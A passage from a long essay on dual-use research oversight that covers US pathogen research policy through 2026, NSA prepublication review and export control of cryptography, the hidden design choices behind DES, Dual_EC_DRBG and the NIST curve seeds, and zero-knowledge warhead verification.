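| September 2014 | Institutional dual-use policy | Gave universities and other funded institutions their own duties to review research |
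| October 2014 | Funding pause | Stopped money for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals |
| January and December 2017 | White House guidance, then a health department framework | Set up case-by-case review of work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens |
| May 2024 | Combined policy | Brought dual-use research and pandemic pathogens under one set of rules |

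The 2012 policy would have caught both H5N1 projects at the proposal stage. If researchers could not reduce the risks enough, an agency could refuse to fund the work, classify it, or ask them to redact their papers voluntarily, an approach that had just failed with the H5N1 papers.

The 2013 framework took a different approach to secrecy. One condition was that researchers should expect to share their results broadly, so officials had a reason not to pay for an experiment if they thought its result would be too dangerous to publish. Another was that the virus could arise through natural evolution, because studying a pathogen that nature would never produce creates a danger without helping anyone prepare for a real one. Epstein criticises the 2024 policy for leaving out this second condition.

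Earlier review need not be very burdensome. Holtcamp cites a study of 3,444 NIH progress summaries from 2009, in which an initial screening flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. But early review requires people to predict what an experiment will find. In 2014, a group of researchers that included Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that results are often unexpected, which makes it hard to weigh risks and benefits accurately. They were responding to other scientists who wanted to curtail such work after a series of accidents at US government laboratories. Those accidents, not any publication, led to the October 2014 pause. In the summer of 2014, Susan Ehrlich, the retired judge on the board, who had voted with Osterholm, wrote in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research.

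These rules applied only to government-funded research or to institutions that took government money. A private company could still do the same experiment with its own funds.

### From the 2025 order to late 2026

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an order to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* said the order overrode the agency's rules for carrying out the 2024 policy. In June, according to the University of Maine, NIH told grantees that it would end funding for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspend the others.

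According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, the order called for a replacement policy within 120 days. That deadline fell in early September 2025. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier oversight rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017.

The new policy bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. An information hazard can count as one of those harms. The seven outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily or infect new species, so the ban would very probably cover the 2011 experiments. Research that only might reach one of the outcomes is eligible for funding if an independent review body recommends it. That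 body must publish its members' names and report each year on its recommendations, without details that could compromise security.

The policy relies heavily on scientists to report their own work correctly. Each applicant must state in writing whether a project could fall under the policy, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. A scientist or institution that answers falsely can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

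Journals still decide for themselves what to publish. The policy suggests that editors "could consider" stricter review of worrying manuscripts, and a project's safety plan may require its scientists to warn a journal before submitting a paper. The policy does not create the system for selective sharing that NSABB called critical in 2012. If a project produced an unexpectedly dangerous result, an editor would face much the same choice as editors did in 2011.

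*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal preparedness office ASPR, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". But even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad definitions could stop work the country needs to respond to outbreaks. The ban does not cover privately funded research, although the government plans to explore ways to include it.

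The ban also doesn't cover purely computational work unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. A test that only puts biology questions to an AI model would therefore normally be allowed. But the policy applies if a proposal includes making or modifying a dangerous agent designed on a computer. The White House is also to convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

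The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. The shorter deadline fell on November 17, 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still advised institutions to watch for that guidance.

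## What did prior review and export control do to cryptography research?

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, to warn that its articles on codes and a symposium planned for that autumn might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA, as Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*.

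Some of the articles concerned public-key cryptography, which Martin Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie had introduced at Stanford the year before. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to share a secret key. In the new scheme, each person has two keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message, but only the other key will decrypt it. Diffie and Hellman had developed the technique without secret material, but the NSA considered it classified, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed Hellman and Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director in 1977.

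Hellman had already tried to avoid topics that concerned the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which ones they were. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, though he noted "at least one contrary view." He told Hellman that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. He also advised against letting two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers, because a long court case would be harder on them. In October the students stood on stage at Cornell University while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

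Reporters soon found that Meyer worked for the NSA, and many academics took his letter for an official threat. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that he had acted on his own initiative, and a declassified internal NSA history agrees. The history adds that Meyer had been promoting the idea inside the agency, where, much as the academics suspected, officials were looking hard for a way to stop cryptography from going public.

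### How a paper could count as an arms export

Meyer's legal argument had some basis in the export rules. Pierce (1984) explains in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* how the rules could cover a mathematics paper. The government's list of munitions included cipher machines. The rules also covered "technical data", which meant any unclassified information that someone could use to design or make a listed item. As in today's rules, sharing such data with a foreign national inside the United States counted as an export, even at a symposium. A talk at Cornell with one foreign student in the audience could therefore need a licence from the State Department. Speaking without one carried a fine of up to $100,000 and two years in prison.

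The rules exempted information that was already in print, which was little help to someone with a new result. Officials could also refuse a licence without going to court.

Judges and government lawyers questioned how far these rules reached. In 1978 an appeals court, hearing a case about missile technology sold to a French company, noted that the basic principles of the diesel engine would count as technical data because they were useful for making military trucks. It decided that the rules covered only information directly related to a specific item on the list. The same year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that applying the rules to the ideas of private cryptographers was unconstitutional as a prior restraint, meaning a government ban imposed before publication.

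Researchers could not rely on that opinion, because the government did not release it for about two years. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) criticised the secrecy and called the export rules "a vague but constant threat" to cryptography. Inman said that lawyers at the NSA and the Defense Department disagreed with the opinion, although he had said in a 1979 speech that he knew of no limits on publishing such work within the United States. Pierce notes that in 1982 three government departments used the threat of the export rules to make the organisers of an optics conference in San Diego withdraw more than a hundred unclassified papers.

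### Secrecy orders on inventions

The government had clearer legal power over inventors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency thought disclosure would harm national security. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, Davida received a secrecy order that threatened him with a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he told anyone but federal agents how the device worked. The order gave no reason or end date and mentioned no way to appeal. The government withdrew it in June 1978, after protests and press coverage.

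Inman called the order a bureaucratic error. Middle managers at the NSA had requested it, but the material could not be classified because it had already appeared in the open literature. The agency had failed to notice this, even though it had the country's greatest concentration of expertise in codes.

A second order, on a cheap voice scrambler invented by a group in Seattle, was deliberate. The NSA's reviewers disagreed about whether it needed protection, and Inman chose secrecy because he thought the agency should err on the side of national security. The government lifted that order too, in October 1978. The NSA then began requiring a board of its most senior staff to agree before it asked for an order. By 1980 only seven of its orders were in force, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

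### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman first tried to get a law. His staff drafted a bill to create a board that could block the spread of sensitive cryptographic information for up to five years, with prison terms for violators. The NSA's history calls the bill "basically dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen such controls.

He had more success in person. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf" with hostile professors, until Michael Heyman, one of the university's leaders, asked them what they would do if the admiral was telling the truth. The discussion led the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. Hellman and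 Davida served on it.

The group proposed a voluntary form of prepublication review, which Wallerstein describes:

1. After consulting the scientific societies, the NSA specifies which areas of research it wants to see.
2. An author sends the manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returns it promptly and explains any change, cut or delay it wants "to the extent feasible".
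4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by a panel of five. The NSA's director appoints two members and the President's science adviser appoints three.
5. The author and the journal decide what to do. Neither has to take part or comply.

The group had considered making review compulsory but rejected the idea, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Its members neither sought nor received security clearances. In May 1980 they voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, on the provisional assumption that open research could endanger national security. The House Committee on Government Operations complained that they had accepted that assumption "on faith". In September 1980 the group's members still had no copies of the Justice Department's opinion that the export rules were unconstitutional.

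Inman told Congress that publication in the United States had led to the loss of intelligence in documented cases, but that he could not describe them in public. He suggested asking the House Intelligence Committee, which had seen the evidence, to announce only its conclusion. The SKIPJACK reviewers later offered the public the same arrangement, and the study group could have asked for something similar by having two or three members cleared to see the evidence. Clearance might have put those members' own research under government review, which is a good reason for a working cryptographer to refuse it. But without cleared members, the group was designing a remedy for a danger that only the NSA could measure.

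Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, wrote that few of the group's members knew much about cryptology. He compared them to biologists gathered to assess research in physics. He also pointed out that some members were or had been consultants to the NSA.

Davida was the only member who rejected the final proposal. In his minority report, he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful for real systems. He feared that a voluntary system would become a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to support its case for controls. An advisory committee to the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the research, also opposed the proposal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*, the committee wanted authors to inform the NSA about their papers without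 waiting for approval. To stop a paper, the NSA would have to take legal action.

### Forty-six papers

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure and judged that two had implications for national security. According to Wallerstein, it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. According to the NSA's history, it also helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who thanked the agency.

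The NSA was still uneasy. It thought it was risky to review a paper when a journal's referees already had copies, and it worried most that a "blockbuster", a single paper containing a breakthrough, would slip through and do serious damage. The early record was too small to show whether this fear was reasonable. If one paper in a thousand were a blockbuster, a batch of 46 would have less than a 5% chance of containing one.

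In 1977 Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman, all then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published RSA, a practical public-key cipher that relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of very large numbers. They offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and received 7,000 requests. The NSA's history says that government cryptologists had discovered the technique five years earlier and still regarded it as secret. The agency had reviewed Rivest's application for NSF money, but the wording was so general that the reviewers "did not spot the threat".

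The government could also restrict research by controlling its funding. In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not pay for parts of his proposed research, and the next day Inman phoned to say that the NSA would like to. Adleman refused because he worried that the agency might classify his results. The NSF approved his grant that December, on the condition that he show it any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. When Rivest faced the same condition, MIT objected and negotiated different wording. MIT already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment.

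Wallerstein warned against copying the voluntary system without considering what made cryptography unusual. The field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Papers that could interfere with the NSA's work were rare. The agency also used cryptography every day and had the skill to judge a manuscript itself, whereas the government had to send the H5N1 papers to an advisory board.

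### How the system faded

Accounts conflict about what happened next. Pierce wrote in 1984 that researchers had largely ignored the system. But 46 papers would have been a large share of such a small field's output, so at least some researchers were cooperating. A few willing institutions such as MIT may have supplied many of the manuscripts. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the process lasted a decade and then "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the process was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that it seemed to have had no lasting chilling effect on research.

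The simplest explanation that fits these accounts is that nobody formally ended the procedure, but fewer and fewer people used it. A voluntary system suited a field where researchers all knew each other, but it had little influence over a large international one. Authors were also free to discuss their results before submitting a paper. Hellman expected that researchers who could not publish would "give 100 talks" instead.

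### Bernstein, Junger and the export of software

By the 1990s, the government had largely stopped trying to control papers and was focusing on products. According to the National Research Council, most encryption software with keys longer than 40 bits was still on the munitions list in 1996, so American companies could freely sell only weak encryption abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, while the 56-bit key used by DES has 65,536 times as many.

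Software made Davida's objection much harder to answer. Source code, the text a programmer writes, explains a method to people and can make a computer carry it out. Two Americans went to court over whether publishing source code was speech or the export of a weapon.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. The department at first appeared to require one for the paper too, and said otherwise only after he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but withdrew its decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case.

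Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department, which had by then taken over regulating the export of most commercial encryption from the State Department, told him in 1997 that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code. He would need a licence to send the same code abroad electronically, even though a foreign reader could type it in from the printed page. Junger lost his court challenge in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court held that the constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

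By then the government had rewritten the rules. From January 2000, companies could sell most mass-market encryption abroad, with keys of any length, after a single technical review. Anyone could post freely available source code online without asking permission, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address. The NSF's advisers had proposed the same approach for papers nineteen years earlier.

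The lawsuits probably contributed to this change, but neither had produced a final ruling against the rules. Commercial pressure may have mattered more, since foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere. The NSA's history cites a 1994 study, which counted 1,952 products in thirty-three countries, when discussing how far DES had spread despite export limits.

### Was the danger real?

Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments and others had adopted the new ideas much more slowly than he had expected, so the damage to intelligence was less dramatic than he had feared. He had also come to worry about the theft of secrets from poorly protected American companies, and said that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly strong encryption could reach them. This is one man's recollection, and most of the evidence is still secret, but he was speaking against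 his own earlier position.

A 1980 Commerce Department study had predicted, for a different reason, that publication would do little harm. It argued that people seldom acquire a technology just by reading about it, without help from those who already use it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with bomb designers support that argument for nuclear weapons. The argument is weaker for ciphers, because a published algorithm is nearly a complete set of instructions. Davida had told Congress that microprocessors let people turn almost abstract ideas into encrypting machines overnight. Inman's explanation was that for years hardly anyone outside governments wanted the machines.

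### Who found the mistakes?

The export rules, the secrecy orders and the voluntary system governed what people could disclose, but none of them tested whether a cipher was secure or a proof was correct. So the NSA could return a manuscript without comment even if its cipher was insecure.

The NSA's staff might well have known about the weaknesses. Inman told Congress in 1980 that the government had already examined every idea to come out of the open research so far, usually some years earlier. The staff could presumably have warned some authors. But the NSA also broke foreign codes, so it benefited when other countries used bad ciphers, and a warning would have revealed what it knew. Outsiders can't tell whether it ever let a flawed cipher through on purpose. Still, they could not treat its silence as approval, even though its reviewers were better qualified than almost anyone to give an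 opinion.

Other academics did this work instead. In 1978 Merkle and Hellman published a public-key cipher based on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a given set add up to a given total. Merkle offered $100 for breaking the simplest version, and Shamir did so in 1982. Merkle then offered $1,000 for breaking the stronger versions. Ernest Brickell won that prize in 1984, nine years before he helped to review SKIPJACK. Cryptographers attacked RSA just as eagerly, and it held up well enough that, according to Corrigan-Gibbs, it protected most encrypted internet traffic in 2014.

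The critics needed no clearance, and anyone could check an attack by using it to decrypt a message, so readers did not have to trust the critics. If Meyer's reading of the law had prevailed, the knapsack cipher might have gone unpublished, or a company might have sold it to customers who had no way to learn that it was broken.

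## What did later disclosure show about secret design choices in cryptography?

The cryptographers who broke the knapsack cipher could read its whole design. Some US government standards also had public designs, but the reasons for parts of them were secret. Users could see the tables and constants but had to trust that whoever chose them had no hidden purpose. For three of these standards, outsiders later learned a good deal about where the numbers came from.

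### The DES tables

IBM began work on the cipher DES after a bank asked it to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. The government adopted DES in 1977 and published all of it, including eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. The rest of the cipher is linear, so without good S-boxes an attacker could find the key with simple algebra. But neither IBM nor its adviser, the NSA, explained how the designers had filled in the tables.

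Many people suspected that DES had a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that its designers could exploit. In 1978 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that the NSA had certified DES as free of any statistical or mathematical weakness, to the best of the agency's knowledge. Hellman, Merkle and others had already worked out several of the design rules by studying the cipher's tables, but could not tell what the rules were for.

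The explanation came from an attack. Around 1990, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began publishing their work on differential cryptanalysis, the technique that the SKIPJACK reviewers later considered. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and the key cancels out of the comparison. If a and b are two inputs, k is part of the key and ⊕ is the exclusive-or operation, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

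The attacker can therefore follow the difference through the cipher without the key until it reaches an S-box. After that, the attacker can only work out how likely each output difference is. For one particular input difference, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs to the first S-box. If the 16 possible output differences were equally common, each would come from two pairs, but one comes from eight.

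The best pattern for attacking DES passes through three S-boxes in every second round, with probability 7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32, or about 1 in 234. The attack in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) needs this to happen six times. The probability of that is 1 in 234⁶, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴, so the attacker needs roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁴ encrypted messages. This was the first published attack on the full cipher that beat trying every key, but it was impractical because the victim would have to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of data chosen by the attacker.

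To see how much the tables mattered, Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, also attacked altered versions of DES. These figures are for an earlier form of the attack, which is slower than trying every key when the real tables are in place:

| S-boxes | Pairs of messages needed |
|---|---|
| The real ones | About 2⁵⁷ |
| Each row a random ordering of the 16 values, as in the real ones' layout | Typically 2⁴³ to 2⁴⁷ |
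| The real ones with a single entry changed | About 2³⁷ |
| Filled in entirely at random | Typically 2²⁰, or about a million |

Tables this good were very unlikely to be an accident. Shortly before the book went to press, Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, told Biham and Shamir that his team had known about the attack in 1974. Coppersmith then published the design rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). Under one rule, no output difference may come from more than eight of the 32 pairs, which is the limit that the first S-box reaches. After discussions with the NSA, the team had kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers.

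Coppersmith was defending his own work, and although readers can check the tables against his rules, they have to take his word for the motive. He also refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether this was the strongest attack his team had known. The designers had not foreseen linear cryptanalysis, an attack Mitsuru Matsui had just developed, which needed about a tenth as much text. Coppersmith wrote that a stricter rule would have given more protection against it, but as far as he could remember the team had not used one.

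The secrecy hurt other designers. The Japanese company NTT promoted its cipher FEAL as better than DES in several respects, but Biham and Shamir broke the eight-round version with about 128 chosen messages. Secrecy may also have affected the SKIPJACK review. Walter Tuchman, one of the five reviewers, had been on the IBM team, so he probably knew about differential attacks long before the public did.

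The disclosure did not resolve the other main complaint about DES, that its 56-bit key was too short. Diffie and Hellman had estimated that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and its two constants

A cryptographic random number generator stretches a short secret value into a long stream of numbers, which software uses to make keys. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four such generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. According to Project Bullrun, a website where cryptographers have collected evidence about Dual_EC_DRBG, the standard included several positive statements about that generator's security.

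The generator uses an elliptic curve, which for this purpose is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point to itself e times is easy for a computer, even if e is enormous. Working out e from the starting point and the result was far beyond any computer of the time. The standard specified two points on the curve, P and Q, without saying how anyone had chosen Q. The generator works like this:

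1. It holds a secret number s. It calculates sP and takes the first coordinate of that point, r.
2. It calculates rQ and outputs the first coordinate of that point, minus its top 16 bits.
3. It calculates rP, and the first coordinate of that point becomes the next s.

An eavesdropper who sees the output should not be able to get from rQ to rP. But suppose someone knows a number e for which eQ = P. Then

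e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP,

and that person can calculate the generator's next secret number. They first have to guess the 16 missing bits, which means trying 65,536 values. About half of these match no point on the curve, leaving some 32,000 candidates, and a little more output shows which is right. After that they can predict everything the generator produces.

Two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, announced this at a cryptography conference in August 2007, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. They could not demonstrate the attack on the official Q because they did not know e. They substituted their own Q, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough for the attack to work. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. They argued that a suitable e always exists for this curve, and that outsiders could not tell whether the designer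 knew it. They suggested giving each copy of the generator its own random Q, or cutting many more bits from the generator's output.

Some insiders had heard the objection earlier. In slides from December 2013, cited in Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey wrote that someone first raised the issue at a meeting of X9, a financial standards committee. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier brought the 2007 warning to a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, writing that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST nevertheless left the generator in the standard.

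In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The reports described an NSA programme that cost $250 million a year and worked partly to "insert vulnerabilities" into commercial systems and to influence standards (Bernstein and Lange, *Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, 2016). They gave Dual_EC_DRBG as an example. Within weeks, the security company RSA was telling developers not to use the generator, which was the default in one of its products, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) by the cryptographer Matthew Green.

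A March 2007 revision of the standard also looks suspicious in hindsight. NIST's first version let users mix in extra input, which happened to interfere with the attack, and the revision removed that obstacle. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) offers the theory that NIST added the extra input innocently and the NSA then persuaded it to make the revision, and asks NIST to explain the history.

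Nobody has publicly produced e, so the evidence that the NSA has it is strong but circumstantial. Outsiders were eventually able to test the DES tables by analysis. They can prove that a back door into Dual_EC_DRBG is possible, but only someone who knows e can prove that anyone does.

NIST withdrew the generator in April 2014 and asked a panel of outside experts to examine how NIST had come to approve it. That July, the panel concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and needed more cryptographers of its own to judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Edward Felten, a computer scientist on the panel, wrote that NIST had seen serious warning signs and had deferred to the NSA each time. Ronald Rivest, a panel member and co-inventor of the RSA cipher, thought it highly likely that the NSA had designed the generator to leak users' keys only to itself.

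### The elliptic-curve seeds

The Dual_EC_DRBG affair renewed doubts about the numbers behind several elliptic curves that NIST had published in 2000 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. One of these curves, P-256, now helps to secure much of the web. The NSA had supplied a "seed" for each curve but, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), did not explain where the seeds came from.

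NIST described the curves as "verifiably" random. A program feeds the seed into a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random, and that number determines part of the curve's equation. Anyone can repeat this step. Hashing the seed stops a designer from choosing a weak curve and working backwards to a seed that produces it, because nobody has a practical way to reverse the hash function.

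But a designer can still try seeds until one gives a weak curve. If the NSA knew of a secret weakness that affected one curve in 2^k, it would have to try about 2^k seeds on average, which is about a million if k is 20 and about a trillion if k is 40. The published seed would look the same as an honest one. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) models this as a game in which a standards authority can choose any curve that the public will accept, and lists the NIST seeds as an example of the supporting data the authority might offer. The paper estimates how much computation such sabotage would take and does not try to establish who has committed it.

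Most specialists doubted that the NSA had done this. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that a weakness common enough to exploit was unlikely to have escaped years of public research. The most popular story also gives the seeds a harmless origin. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who reportedly generated them in 1997, recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but could not remember the exact words. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding the phrase.

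No such phrase was behind the seeds. In October 2026 an Anthropic employee put the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The model found the answer in under 30 minutes. The NSA's program had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and taken 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed until one gave a usable curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced all five of the main seeds with his own code:

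| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Usable curves passed over first |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | May 18, 1997, 14:45:34 | 0 |
| P-521 | August 8, 1997, 01:12:04 | 0 |
| P-256 | August 16, 1997, 01:52:34 | 1 |
| P-384 | August 30, 1997, 14:50:08 | 0 |
| P-224 | April 3, 1998, 12:52:07 | 3 |

Nobody has explained why the program passed over some usable curves. A suspicious reader could say that the NSA was picking the curves it wanted, so Valsorda calculated how many options it could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶. If the NSA could start at any of those seconds and pick any of the first 16 usable curves, it had about 2³⁰ options. Bernstein and Lange had once described a way to target a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it required about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. With 2³⁰ options, the NSA could have targeted only a weakness that affected at least about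 one curve in a billion.

This nearly eliminates the suspicion that someone rigged the curves, and anyone can rerun the calculation without trusting Anthropic or the NSA. It does not prove that the curves are strong, since a random choice can be unlucky. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) lists some smaller gaps, including one seed for a different family of curves and the origin of most of the curves' starting points.

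### How much was the assurance worth?

The NSA helped prepare all three federal standards, and officials vouched for each in much the same way, without explaining how its numbers were chosen. Later evidence made a trapdoor in the DES tables or the curve seeds look much less likely, and a back door in Dual_EC_DRBG look much more likely.

The value of an assurance depends on whether officials would also have given it for a rigged design. In terms of odds,

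odds that the design is sound, after the assurance = odds before × (chance of the assurance if sound ÷ chance of the assurance if rigged).

An official assurance that a design is secure should not change anyone's mind if officials would give it whether or not it was true. Dual_EC_DRBG is good evidence that the NSA was about as likely to vouch for its own constants if they were compromised as if they were secure. It is weaker evidence about NIST, whose staff may have believed what they were told.

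These three cases cannot show how often such assurances are false. They are famous because people were suspicious and because most or all of the truth came out, through rediscovery, a leak and a lucky guess about a clock. A well-hidden back door would not be among them, nor would the many constants that nobody had reason to question. SKIPJACK also held up after the government declassified it, but adding it to get three successes out of four would not make the success rate more meaningful. The NSA was involved in all of these cases, so they are weak evidence about other institutions.

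The cases suggest asking who could exploit a flaw. Any foreign agency that discovered differential cryptanalysis could have exploited a weakness in the DES tables, and American banks would have suffered. A back door in Dual_EC_DRBG is useful only to someone who knows the secret number e, so the NSA could have planted one at little risk to the users it was supposed to protect. Choosing a weak class of curves would have been risky, because other mathematicians might have found the weakness. Readers of an AI company's safety report can similarly ask who would benefit from a flaw in an unexplained danger threshold, since the company gains if the threshold is too lenient and outsiders may be unable to tell.

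### What a public record would have settled

Five clock readings and a few lines of code would have been enough to explain how the curves were chosen. The NSA could have published them in 2000 without revealing anything useful, and people would not have spent years guessing at jokes as the source. The record also had to be written at the time, because Solinas, who seems to have been honest, misremembered and sent people looking in the wrong place.

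Dual_EC_DRBG's designers could have produced Q by hashing a published phrase, and then nobody, including the NSA, would have known e. An honest designer would have lost nothing by doing this, so their failure to do it was already a reason for suspicion in 2007.

DES is the hard case because publishing its design rules in 1977 would have settled the argument about the tables but also revealed differential cryptanalysis to everyone. IBM could have shown the rules to a few cleared outsiders or published a cryptographic commitment to them. The commitment would at least have proved in 1994 that Coppersmith's rules were as old as he said.

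A record of design choices is less convincing when it is made afterwards, even if every word is true. Some designers derive their constants from familiar numbers such as pi to show that the constants have no hidden purpose. But the designer still chooses the number, the hash function and the way of writing the digits. With ten plausible options for each, there are 1,000 combinations, enough to find a weakness that affects one curve in 1,000. The designer could then publish only the recipe that produced the weak curve. To rule this out, the designer has to publish the recipe before anyone knows which curve it will produce.

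## Can a claim be verified without revealing what it rests on?

The SKIPJACK reviewers had to see the cipher before they could vouch for it, and the public had to trust the reviewers. Cryptographers have known since the 1980s that a person can sometimes prove a claim to a sceptic without revealing anything else. This technique is called a zero-knowledge proof, and Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff with introducing it. Physicists have since adapted it to inspecting nuclear warheads, and related methods now let an outsider run a secret test on a secret AI model.

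### Inspecting a warhead without learning its design

Past arms control treaties dealt with missiles and bombers, which inspectors can count. A treaty on dismantling warheads would need inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held a real one. Otherwise, a country could hand over fakes and keep its weapons. But a radiation measurement good enough to expose a fake would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design.

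The usual answer was an information barrier, a machine that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. The host, the country that owns the warhead, has to be sure that the machine doesn't leak what it measures, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't tampered with it. The more complicated the machine, the harder it is to satisfy either side.

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed verifying warheads without ever recording the secret. They explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number, without telling him what it is. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob looks into nine pairs of his choice and finds that they match,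 so he can be fairly confident that the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, and Bob has learned almost nothing else, because each total includes a random number he doesn't know.

The researchers developed this into a full inspection procedure, which they published in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). It uses a beam of neutrons and detectors in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with. An earlier version, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, gives the steps:

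1. The two sides choose a reference warhead at random from a site where warheads are deployed. They bring it and the items for inspection to one facility in sealed containers.
2. They agree on a number, N, which is the count a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces which angles and detector positions to measure.
4. For each position, the host works out how many neutrons a real warhead would let through. The host then secretly preloads two detectors with enough bubbles to bring the total up to N.
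5. The inspector chooses which of the two detectors to use on the reference warhead and which on the item.
6. After both measurements, the inspector counts the bubbles. If the two objects match, every detector shows about N.

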